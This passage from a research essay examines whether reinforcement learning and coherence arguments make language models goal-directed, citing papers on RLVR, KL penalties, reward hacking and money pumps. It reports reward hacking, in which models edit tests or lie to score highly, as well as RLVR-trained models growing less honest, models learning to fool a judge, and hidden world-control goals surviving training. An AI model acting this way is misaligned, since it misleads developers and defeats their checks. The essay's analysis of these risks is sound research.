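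In practice, models lose variety more readily than the formula implies. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that the ideal solution gives no reason to change the relative probabilities of correct answers, yet researchers keep finding that outputs become less diverse after RLVR. *ARMOR* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The usual penalty discourages a model from writing things that the reference model would be unlikely to write, but not from abandoning things that the reference model would have written. The paper's experiments restarted training from a model's best checkpoint, just before further training made it worse, and tried penalties of various strengths. None of them kept training stable while still improving the model. This loss of variety weakens the case for seeing the model as a simulator that can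 play any character, at least on the tasks that developers train for.

Engineers have their own reasons to limit how much training changes a model. In small-scale tests, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when reward was rare, a standard algorithm got worse over training without a penalty for moving away from the model's own recent version. This kind of penalty steadies each update, but because it doesn't tie the model to a model of human text, it doesn't limit the total change over many updates.

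### How much of the training is reinforcement

The leading laboratories conceal key details of how they train reasoning models, as DAPO's developers complain, so any industry-wide figure for 2025 or 2026 would be a guess. DeepSeek, however, reported in December 2025 that its post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. That budget covers all post-training, not only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also said that open models are weak on hard tasks partly because too little is spent on post-training. For 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that a single cluster runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. These are isolated environments where models can run programs and use tools during post-training and testing.

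*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose text now includes work from 2026, describes budgets for reinforcement learning as growing rapidly. More spending on the same tasks brings diminishing returns, however. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, fits performance to an S-shaped curve:

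$$r_C=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power spent, $r_0$ the starting performance, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{mid}$ the computing power needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1, reaches 40% at $C_{mid}$, about 56% with ten times as much computing power, and just under 60% with a hundred times as much.

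Developers who want more from reinforcement learning therefore have a reason to add new tasks, as DeepSeek has done. It used a standard training algorithm, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and environments. The variety matters for the question of goals because a model trained on a few kinds of problem can succeed with a few routines.

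Reinforcement learning may change a model less than the computing power spent on it suggests. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that RLVR spends most of its computing power on writing answers and makes relatively few changes to the weights. To compare the stages of training, he uses admittedly invented probabilities that a model produces a difficult proof: $10^{-50}$ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. By these numbers, pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and later training only about eight times. Byrnes concludes that current models get their abilities mainly from imitation.

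He seems right about where the abilities come from, but the number of doublings is a poor measure of how much behaviour changes. Those last eight doublings turn a system that almost never finds the proof into one that finds it nearly a third of the time. In the programming example, the trick went from one in a million to 95.5% in only about 20 doublings.

### Retraining a predictor on its own behaviour

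Reinforcement learning can also repair a weakness that a predictor has as a planner. One way to get purposeful behaviour from a predictor, called goal-conditioning, is to ask what an agent would do next *given that it succeeds*. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) shows why this goes wrong and what happens when developers retrain the model on its own actions.

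Their example is a race in the mountains. A runner can take a fast path over a ridge or a slow one through a forest. The ridge path later forks. One branch leads to the finish, where the runner is certain to win the prize, and the other leads into a chasm. The forest path also forks, and both branches reach the finish, but so late that the runner has only a 3/4 chance of winning. In the data, runners choose at random at every fork.

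In this data, half of the runners who took the ridge won, against three quarters of those who took the forest. A predictor trained on it therefore takes the ridge only 40% of the time when it conditions on winning. Yet the ridge would be a certain win for the predictor, because at the next fork it would again condition on winning and always choose the safe branch. Its first choice doesn't account for this, because it is based on the results of runners who chose less carefully later on. Better prediction doesn't help, since the model already predicts those runners perfectly.

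Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence and measure it as the KL divergence between the policy's actual behaviour and the behaviour its own future returns would imply. If developers retrain the model on its own runs, the data no longer contain falls from the ridge. Conditioning on success again raises the ridge's share from 40% to 47%, and after ten rounds in all it reaches about 90%. The average prize rises from 0.625 with random choices to 0.85 after one round and 0.87 after two, and approaches 1 with further rounds.

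They prove that the expected return never falls from one round to the next. If the original data give every action some probability, the process converges to the best possible policy, and incoherence disappears in the limit. They also prove that when actions have predictable results, doubling the number of rounds has the same effect as doubling the reward.

If the penalty in each round ties the model to the version from the round before, ten rounds with a beta of 1 have the same result in a one-step task as one complete round with a beta of 0.1. A correct answer that starts with a probability of 0.1% would reach 95.7%, even though no single round allowed a large change. The penalty restrains the model in the long run only if developers keep measuring from the same starting point.

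The result answers the objection that a predictor is the wrong kind of thing to act coherently towards a goal. It may start out incoherent, but retraining corrects this. But the proofs assume exact conditioning and tasks of limited length. The experiments used 140 small random decision problems with at most 122 states, which is tiny compared with a language model. Coherence and return rose together over four rounds, with an average correlation of 0.978. Karwowski and Douglas leave open how well prompting and fine-tuning a real language model match the mathematics. They also define coherence only as whether present choices fit future ones. The goal comes from the reward, and the proofs don't show that it extends beyond the task.

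### Does the model come to pursue reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward only strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, so the trained system need not aim for reward. For example, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to put rubbish in bins without trying to increase the reward its trainers record.

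A technical problem that DeepSeek describes fits Turner's view. Its computing cluster sometimes interrupts a model in the middle of an answer. If the system restarted those answers from scratch, short ones would be more likely to finish, so the training data would contain too many of them and the model would learn to write briefly. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token and resuming where the model left off. A model trained with restarts would become terse because of the interruptions, but that wouldn't mean it was trying to avoid them.

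Kokotajlo (2025) sets out the opposing case in *AI Goals Forecast*. He considers Agent-3, an imagined future system that understands how its developers train it. If Agent-3 aims at anything other than reinforcement, it will sometimes score lower in training than a system that cares only about reinforcement, and training will then push it towards caring about reinforcement. In the programming example, a model that wants to write honest software scores 1, while a model that wants the highest score finds the trick and scores 2.

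Kokotajlo gives several reasons for doubt. If the scoring is accurate enough that honest work always earns the most, no such pressure exists. People also learn from reward, but few make reward itself their goal, though drug addicts may come closest. It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do once nobody was scoring it. The system might instead acquire goals that were correlated with reward during training, such as gaining knowledge or resources. It could also pursue different goals in different circumstances.

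These positions conflict less than they appear to. Turner denies that reward must become the goal, while Kokotajlo describes which goal would score best if training could find it. Whether training finds it depends on how often honest work fails to earn the highest score, and on whether a general desire for reward is easier to learn than a set of habits that each earn some reward.

Much of this disagreement also makes little difference to whether reinforcement learning produces goal-directed systems. A model whose goal is to write a program that passes the tests and a model whose goal is the reward for passing them will both try another approach when their first attempt fails. The length and variety of the tasks matter more. A system can solve one fixed task with a memorised routine, like the rat that always walks three steps to the lever. DeepSeek trained V3.2 in more than 1,800 environments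 with 85,000 prompts, and designed V4 to keep its earlier reasoning throughout a long task with tools. Across so many situations, checking progress and changing course should earn more reward than any set of memorised routines.

This pressure stops at the end of the task, because the score normally doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards. A model that had the goal of controlling the world but behaved well in training would get no extra reward for that goal. Training wouldn't remove the goal either, so such goals could still arise. Reinforcement learning also doesn't add an explicit utility function, since the trained system is still a network that outputs token probabilities.

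### What reward hacking reveals

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. It is an old problem. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Srivastava and Aggarwal list reward hacking among the persistent difficulties of reinforcement learning for language models. KL penalties do not reliably prevent it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments in which a penalty raised models' scores on the imperfect reward at a given distance from the original model, but did not make them better at what people really wanted.

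Automatic checks remove the reward model's errors but introduce others. Byrnes writes that some early RLVR environments contained bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating, and that heavy users found the resulting reasoning models more dishonest than earlier ones. The user reports are anecdotal, and developers can fix individual bugs. But he worries more generally that RLVR selects for success by any available means, and so makes models more competent but somewhat less honest. Developers may be able to reduce this loss of honesty, but he doubts that they can eliminate it.

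For tasks that no simple program can check, DeepSeek now has the model itself grade answers against written criteria, and trains its grading and writing together. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring highly robust. But if the model can't detect an error when writing, it may also miss it when grading.

Reward hacking is strong evidence that training selects for the score rather than what developers intended it to measure, but weaker evidence that a model's goal is reward. Either a model that has learned to make tests pass or one whose only goal is reward might edit the tests. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to put the finished model where passing the tests no longer brings reward and see whether it still edits them.

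## Can learning from human text carry a system far beyond human ability?

A system that learns from human text can probably become more capable than any single person, because nobody has every skill that people have written about. To become far more capable than everyone, it probably also needs a way to test new ideas, such as experiments, games or proof checkers. If so, more and more of the ability of the most capable systems will come from selection by outcomes, and the classical theory of AI risk will fit them better than it fits a chatbot. But that selection can happen in training or in a separate search program, so the system itself need not have goals about the world.

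### Where ability comes from

The central question in this debate is the title of a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, *Where do you get your capabilities from?* The same kinds of subtask keep coming up in the world, and a system is capable if some process has given it solutions to them. A programmer can write solutions by hand, but there are far too many to write them all. A search can consider different options and keep whatever works, which tailcalled calls consequentialism. Or a system can copy someone who already has the solutions.

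Language models mostly copy what people write. Recipe writers choose steps because they lead to an edible dinner, so a model that learns to write recipes benefits from those choices without tasting anything. According to the essay, imitation should reach human level "and a bit beyond", since one model can learn from the best people in every field at once. Beyond that point there is nobody to copy, so further progress has to come from choosing actions by their consequences.

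The essay then claims that consequentialism is the root of all capabilities. Programmed and copied abilities come from people, who got theirs from evolution and from trying things out.

This is persuasive partly because tailcalled uses the word broadly enough to cover evolution, markets and even gradient descent. A process that selects things by their consequences need not produce something that chooses that way. Evolution, for example, selected birds' wings for their effects, but wings don't choose anything. In a related discussion, tailcalled gives the example of a system that looks up its actions in a table of expected utilities, where the consequentialism belongs to whoever calculated the table. The argument therefore supports the claim that outcomes must guide the *making* of a far-superhuman system more strongly than the claim that such a system will itself be goal-directed. However,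 a table only works if someone can list the situations in advance, and a system that faces new ones must do some of the choosing itself.

### Byrnes's sealed box

Steven Byrnes takes up tailcalled's question in *Foom & Doom 2*. When the next letter in a pretraining text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. In human brains, hearing a word improves predictions of sounds, but saying it requires commands to the mouth, and there is no simple translation from one to the other. People imitate because they want to, whereas a pretrained model can imitate without wanting anything. For example, people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

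Byrnes therefore thinks that when a current language model does something clever, 99% of the explanation is that a human would have done it in similar circumstances. His invented figures for a difficult proof, in which pretraining accounts for most of the increase in the proof's probability, assume that the proof resembles what people write. If the proof needed an idea found nowhere in the training text, its probability after pretraining might be $10^{-20}$, and no feasible number of attempts would produce a success for reinforcement learning to reward.

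In 2026 Byrnes added a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans have in effect been through this already. Their brains have changed little since 30,000 BC, and nobody gave them textbooks, yet they invented writing, science and industry. Byrnes believes that language models as we know them could not do anything comparable.

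He argues that the models would have to store new knowledge in their weights, not just in notes. Suppose people who had never heard of linear algebra had to invent it in one-hour shifts, each leaving notes for the next. The subject has many connected concepts, such as matrices, bases, rank and determinants, and each takes time to absorb. However good the notes were, each person would run out of time before catching up.

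Something must then select which new ideas go into the weights. If the models keep every idea they rate as correct, they will sometimes keep mistakes and build on them. Suppose 1% of accepted ideas are wrong and a new idea depends on 100 accepted ideas. The chance that all 100 are right is about 37%. Byrnes concludes that the selection has to be based on consequences.

The influence of human text would shrink over the centuries. If the models started with 33 trillion tokens of human text and trained on 10 trillion new tokens a year, human text would make up about 3% of the total after a century. Byrnes expects the decency the models learned from human text to fade as well. He thinks a box that produced centuries of science would either need ruthless agents at the start or create them along the way.

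The best-supported part of this argument is that the models need an outside check. The claim that such a check would make them ruthless has much weaker support. A proof checker tests mathematics against something other than the models' opinions, but it rewards only valid proofs. However, a civilisation in a box would also have to decide which theorems were worth proving and which machines were worth building. A proof checker can't decide that, and whatever did would look more like a general objective.

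One objection is that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn too. Byrnes answers with an example from chess, in which AlphaZero trains until it has a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and a language model then studies records of every stage of its improvement. Byrnes is sure that the language model could not continue the trend to 3,500 without further training. (A player with that rating would be expected to score about 99.7% against one rated 2,500.) His reason is that the model would have to imitate a process of self-play and correction rather than a player.

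One of Byrnes's critics replied that an imitator could succeed if it had access to the game and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Another suggested that a language model could write out positions, look ahead, correct its estimates and train on the corrections. These schemes might well work, but in both the model learns from how games turn out, which Byrnes says is necessary.

### When prediction is harder than writing

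Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of the classical theory, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Someone who picks 89 and 97 can easily multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still write the line in an instant, but no known method for ordinary computers can factorise the product in a reasonable time.

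Many ordinary texts have the same structure. Scientists run an experiment and write down the result, while a model has to predict the result from the description of the method. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake they will make requires understanding them very well. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

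Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that predicting human text is harder than being a human. Some commenters objected that the comparison doesn't specify how well either must be done. Predicting text moderately well might be easier than functioning as a person, even if predicting it almost perfectly would be much harder. They accepted the narrower claim that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human level, and Yudkowsky defends that claim in his replies.

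The narrower claim refutes the view that human text sets a strict ceiling, but it doesn't show how far training will get. Suppose one token in a million takes superhuman insight to predict, and a better model would raise that token's probability from 1% to 50%. The loss on that token would fall by about 3.9, but the average loss per token would fall by only about four millionths. Training would probably find many easier improvements first.

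The pseudonymous writer DragonGod is more optimistic about prediction, arguing that training produces whatever ability a task demands. Noughts and crosses demands very little and Go demands much more. Predicting all of human writing, on this view, demands general intelligence, and there is no reason for the resulting ability to stop at the human level. DragonGod admitted that he or she had not yet written the full argument, and the short version assumes training of unlimited power. It is therefore better evidence about what an ideal predictor could do than about what developers can afford to build.

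Text records facts about the world as well as about the people who wrote it, through material such as tide tables, laboratory results and the output of computer programs. The clearest example of learning from something other than people is a model trained on protein sequences, which contain regularities that no human put there. When a critic raised this example, tailcalled answered that evolution is itself a consequentialist process, so these models' ability still comes from one.

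That answer preserves the claim about where ability comes from, but it weakens the claim about a human limit. If a model gets its ability from evolution, its limit depends on what evolution recorded in proteins, and it may detect patterns that no biologist can. A predictor with enough data about the physical world could therefore forecast the effects of an action far better than people can, but it would not by itself choose the action. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* says that such predictors are useful to systems that choose by consequences, because those systems need a good model of the world. Prediction may therefore strengthen goal-directed systems rather than replace them.

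### Would human restraint survive?

Some of Byrnes's critics accept that models would have to learn from results but expect humanlike restraint to survive. Their main example is human beings, who built all of science by pursuing goals and learning from success and failure, though most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts through an unusual kind of internal reward, and that nobody yet knows how to write a similar reward for an AI.

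One critic suggested that developers could keep training a model's character throughout its life instead of only at the start. The model could also interpret new experiences using its existing values, as people do, and check whether a new habit fits them. Another critic thought good character had a more than 50% chance of prevailing, at least in systems around human level, but was somewhat more nervous about superintelligence.

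Byrnes thinks character training depends on the influence of human text, which he expects to fade. At present, developers can train a model to describe itself as honest and get more honest behaviour, because people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, the same training would produce a liar. The further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less reason developers have to trust the link between the words and the behaviour. Developers could instead use a fixed model as a judge, but Byrnes expects that strong training would teach the model to fool the judge and that weak training would not correct the drift.

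He has identified a serious difficulty, but he may be too confident about dilution. Later learning builds on earlier learning, so the share of training that came from human text is a poor measure of its remaining influence. Developers also don't have to seal the box. They can keep adding human writing, and people can keep reviewing the results and choosing the problems. The sealed box is a good test of whether AI could replace human civilisation as a source of new knowledge, but a company can make a great deal of money from systems that fail this test.

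### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Current systems offer a partial test, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) already trains them on whether their answers work. If RLVR only brings out abilities the pretrained model already had, the resulting reasoning models still depend on human text for nearly everything they can do.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while the same model after reinforcement learning always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt, the scores are 2% and 60%. With 128 attempts, they are about 92% and 60%, so the pretrained model solves more of the problems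 when it gets enough attempts.

The actual results followed this pattern, though less dramatically. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

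Guessing does not seem to explain the original models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and found that the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it got right. The original models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions improved its results at every number of attempts they tested. In these experiments, then, models gained abilities from imitation but not from reinforcement learning.

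*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After training, the model solved 29 problems that the original model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The original model also solved all 29 when it sampled 64 answers to each problem. But in a longer training run, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 40.8% even under lenient scoring, which the researchers consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

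Reinforcement learning has trouble adding abilities because it can't reward a success that never occurs. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher to supply the missing successes. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that a model could solve only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning to a wider set. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, though part of the gain came from the teacher's examples.

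Other researchers have asked whether a model can discover how to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, but never showed it $f(g(x))$. If $g$ doubled every letter in a word and $f$ reversed the word, for example, the model would have to double the letters and then reverse the result. Reinforcement learning taught it the combination, and the skill transferred to new settings.

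In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning helped models go from solving chains of two algebra problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if they had already seen some two-part examples. Without those examples they didn't improve, even though they could solve each part separately. Qu found the same difficulty in three small models. Some that had mastered every individual skill still failed to learn the combination because no complete solution came up during training. A modest number of worked combinations was enough to get learning started.

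A result from the number puzzle Countdown is harder to explain as mere amplification. Players combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target, as in 12/4 + 5 = 8. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with longer puzzles built on that form. The original model could write such expressions but almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. Reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles taught the model to use the missing form correctly.

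In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems also raised accuracy on chains of three, from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. New strategies seem much harder to learn. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem from 13% to over 80%, but accuracy stayed near zero on most tests that required a qualitatively different approach.

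These studies suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model new combinations of skills once the model sometimes succeeds by chance, but that such training rarely produces a completely new method. Qu is probably right that the dispute has no single answer, because the result depends on what the model could do beforehand. Most of the evidence comes from small models and short problems, so we can infer little from it about the limits of the largest training runs.

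Even the pessimistic results allow for large practical gains. A pretrained model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time would complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it would complete the task 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but for practical purposes its ability to finish the task is new. In principle, a system could outperform every human on very long tasks in the same way, using only steps that a human could take.

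These results also don't imply a ceiling at the human level. A model that learns to solve three-part problems can then start to solve some longer ones, and the next round of training can reward those successes. To keep improving, it needs a steady supply of problems just within its reach and a reliable way to grade them. AlphaZero got both from self-play, while language models have them mainly in mathematics and programming.

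### What a new proof can show

A language model that proves something no mathematician had proved is doing more than repeating its training text, and tailcalled never denied that models can do this. The proof alone doesn't settle where the ability came from. The model may have combined known methods from two fields that few people have studied together. An imitator that has read everything could do that, and the result would go a bit beyond the human frontier.

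Alternatively, search may be responsible. If a model has one chance in 10,000 of writing a correct proof, 50,000 attempts give it a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and a proof checker can then discard the failures. Because the checker selects the model's guesses only by whether they work, the whole arrangement is consequentialist in tailcalled's sense even if the model is a pure predictor.

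Reinforcement learning could also explain the success. Researchers could test this by giving the pretrained model the same number of attempts and the same checker. If it also found the proof, human text and search were enough. If it failed after a great many attempts and the model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded, that would be good evidence that the extra training had helped. Researchers would also need to know how many failures the developers discarded and how much help people gave, for example by choosing the problem or suggesting a lemma. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because the leading laboratories are secretive.

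Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof easily and with very few errors. A new drug, by contrast, needs years of trials, and it may never be clear whether a political strategy worked. A system could therefore go far beyond people in mathematics while staying much closer to their level in fields where results are slow or ambiguous.

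## Does avoiding exploitation require a utility function?

An agent can avoid exploitation, in the theory's narrow sense, without maximising a utility function. As long as it plans ahead, it can leave some pairs of options unranked and avoid any series of trades that guarantees a loss. But a system that already has goals, and wastes resources because those goals conflict, still has a reason to become more consistent, and its developers have a similar reason to fix it.

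The question matters because a *coherence argument* seems to show that very capable AIs will be utility maximisers, however they are trained. According to the argument, an agent whose preferences break certain axioms will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. A very capable AI wouldn't keep making such choices, so it would obey the axioms, and anything that obeys them behaves like an expected utility maximiser. People in AI safety had been discussing such arguments for about fifteen years when the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that the theorems they cite don't support the conclusion.

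### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The traveller who ranked Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam can illustrate them:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the traveller prefers one or is exactly indifferent. No two trips are impossible to compare.
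- **Transitivity.** If Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
- **Continuity.** A gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam beats a guaranteed trip to Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is high enough, and loses to it if the chance is low enough.
- **Independence.** Because the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, they also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. The outcome that both gambles share makes no difference.

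The lottery method for measuring utilities depends on these axioms. A traveller with incomplete preferences might find no odds that made the gamble exactly as good as Bangkok, only a wide range of odds at which they couldn't say which was better.

The theorem is about the structure of preferences and contains nothing about losing money, so a coherence argument needs a separate reason to think that breaking an axiom makes an agent worse off.

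### How a money pump works

The usual argument that avoiding exploitation requires a utility function is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can charge it a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. The agent is then three cents poorer with the same apple, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

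These preferences break transitivity. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) examines whether similar arguments can support every axiom. It defines a money pump as a case where an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. Without that knowledge, the loss might show only that the agent was badly informed.

Philosophers usually take money pumps to show that certain preferences are irrational. The argument about AI depends instead on a prediction that advanced systems won't have such preferences. People can stay irrational all their lives, so the prediction requires some process that removes these preferences.

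### Every behaviour maximises something

Some utility function fits any behaviour, and Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses this against coherence arguments: even if an AI is certain to behave like an expected utility maximiser, this tells us nothing about what it will do. For any policy, let $h$ be the complete history up to some moment and $a$ an action, and define

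$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. So a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function, as does an agent that always picks the alphabetically first action. Neither is exploitable in any obvious way, and neither seems to have goals.

The same trick can be used to defend the fruit trader. Bales (2023) notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that such an agent might value a banana most at first, then a carrot, then an apple. If so, it bought what it most wanted each time.

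The construction needs a small change if a policy can end its own run. Suppose a machine could run for 100 steps but its policy switches it off at step 10. It scores 10 if it follows the policy. If it refuses at step 10 and follows the policy afterwards, it scores 0 for that step but 99 in total, so the original policy no longer maximises $U$. Someone who had co-written an earlier paper using the construction pointed out that this can be fixed by giving no further utility after the first departure from the policy, so that refusing scores only 9. Shah replied that he had assumed a run with no end, where the problem doesn't arise.

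Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but that the evidence for this has to come from facts about people and training, not from the axioms. He therefore doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He also expects a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. The function that rewards each twitch of the robot isn't simple, because it lists everything the robot does.

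*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* avoids this emptiness by assuming a world without chance in which the agent cares only about the state at a fixed final time. Suppose a robot can reach either the kitchen or the garden from both the hall and the stairs. It always ends in the kitchen when it starts in the hall, and in the garden when it starts on the stairs. If it cares only about the final room, it must value the two rooms equally, but if it can care about its whole route, any ranking is possible.

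However, this restriction is an assumption about the agent's goals, and many useful goals don't fit it. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that an agent can maximise a utility function without seizing everything, because it can care about more than the material state of the world. For example, it might value doing a job within its instructions. An agent that cares only about whether a single house survives would still want more power, to make the house a little safer. But this familiar objection doesn't apply if the agent also cares enough about how it protects the house.

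### A force instead of a proof

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it is still relevant. Coherence matters for a forecast if it makes some behaviour more likely. An observer can invent a utility function for a system even if the system isn't coherent given its actual preferences.

Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants the user to have a gym membership, a better one if possible, and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Someone could still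 claim that it wanted this exact series of purchases, in which case it would have no such reason.

An agent whose inconsistent choices waste resources may notice and correct itself, its developers may correct it, or more consistent rivals may beat it. Grace thinks the result will usually resemble the original agent. An agent that trades anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of trades, and even less likely to start twitching. Because it wastes less, it will also pursue its original aims more effectively, so Grace thinks coherence pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour.

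One critic objected that Grace's argument needs preferences that exist separately from behaviour, and that nobody knows how to identify them. Grace answered with an analogy of two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably move once the couple resolve their disagreement. The analogy shows that hidden conflict can affect later behaviour, but it is less helpful for a neural network, where it may be unclear what counts as one of the partners.

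Grace doesn't claim that the pressure towards coherence is strong. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and they reliably break the axioms in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, if a system is already at least slightly goal-directed. The pressure to fix an assistant depends on how much money it loses, since a loss of a million dollars a week certainly justifies the work but a loss of one dollar may not.

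### Yudkowsky and Byrnes on what the agent cares about

In a much later exchange under Shah's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles. In his view, natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked their options. He does not think the argument fails just because one can imagine an agent that likes going round in circles.

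Steven Byrnes responded that this argument makes two claims. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and the second is that, if so, a highly competent agent will behave in the dangerous ways the classical theory describes. Coherence supports only the second claim. An agent whose only desire was to act at random without planning could satisfy that desire perfectly, and no coherence theorem would rule this out.

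Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a good reason to believe the first part. He objects that people present the conclusion as if it followed from mathematics, when it depends on a forecast about what developers will do. Another participant thought he was defining "coherence arguments" too narrowly, since many of them include claims about training and selection. That dispute is partly about a label, and the forecast needs its own evidence either way.

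Byrnes illustrates how much depends on the first part with a classroom stock market whose teenage players want prices to match their favourite numbers, such as 666, and don't care about finishing with lots of pretend money. The market would be full of obvious opportunities for profit, and the theorem would fail. A critic answered that these players would soon run out of money and leave the market to players who traded coherently. Byrnes accepted this only in part, because the disputed question about AI is whether systems care almost exclusively about outcomes.

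The critic is right about markets in which losses remove players. Training discourages waste only to the extent that waste lowers the score. Suppose a programming model installs a library, removes it and installs it again. If the score depends only on whether the final program passes its tests, training will hardly discourage this detour unless it uses up the time allowed. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives good reason to expect a model to be consistent about whatever the score measures, over the length of the task, but much less reason to expect it to have one consistent ranking of everything that could happen in the world.

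Byrnes lists three arguments people give for the first part: external competition, internal competition and training. He thinks all three point in the right direction. A commenter on Shah's essay gave a version of the argument from internal competition. If any part of a system has a goal, that part has a reason to remove habits that get in its way, so a partly goal-directed system may become more so over time. This assumes that the part can change the rest of the system. A model with fixed weights can do that only to a limited extent, for example by writing notes and instructions to itself.

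### Agents that leave some options unranked

The critics so far accept that an unexploitable agent will look like a maximiser of something. Thornley denies this, because an agent can violate completeness without being exploitable.

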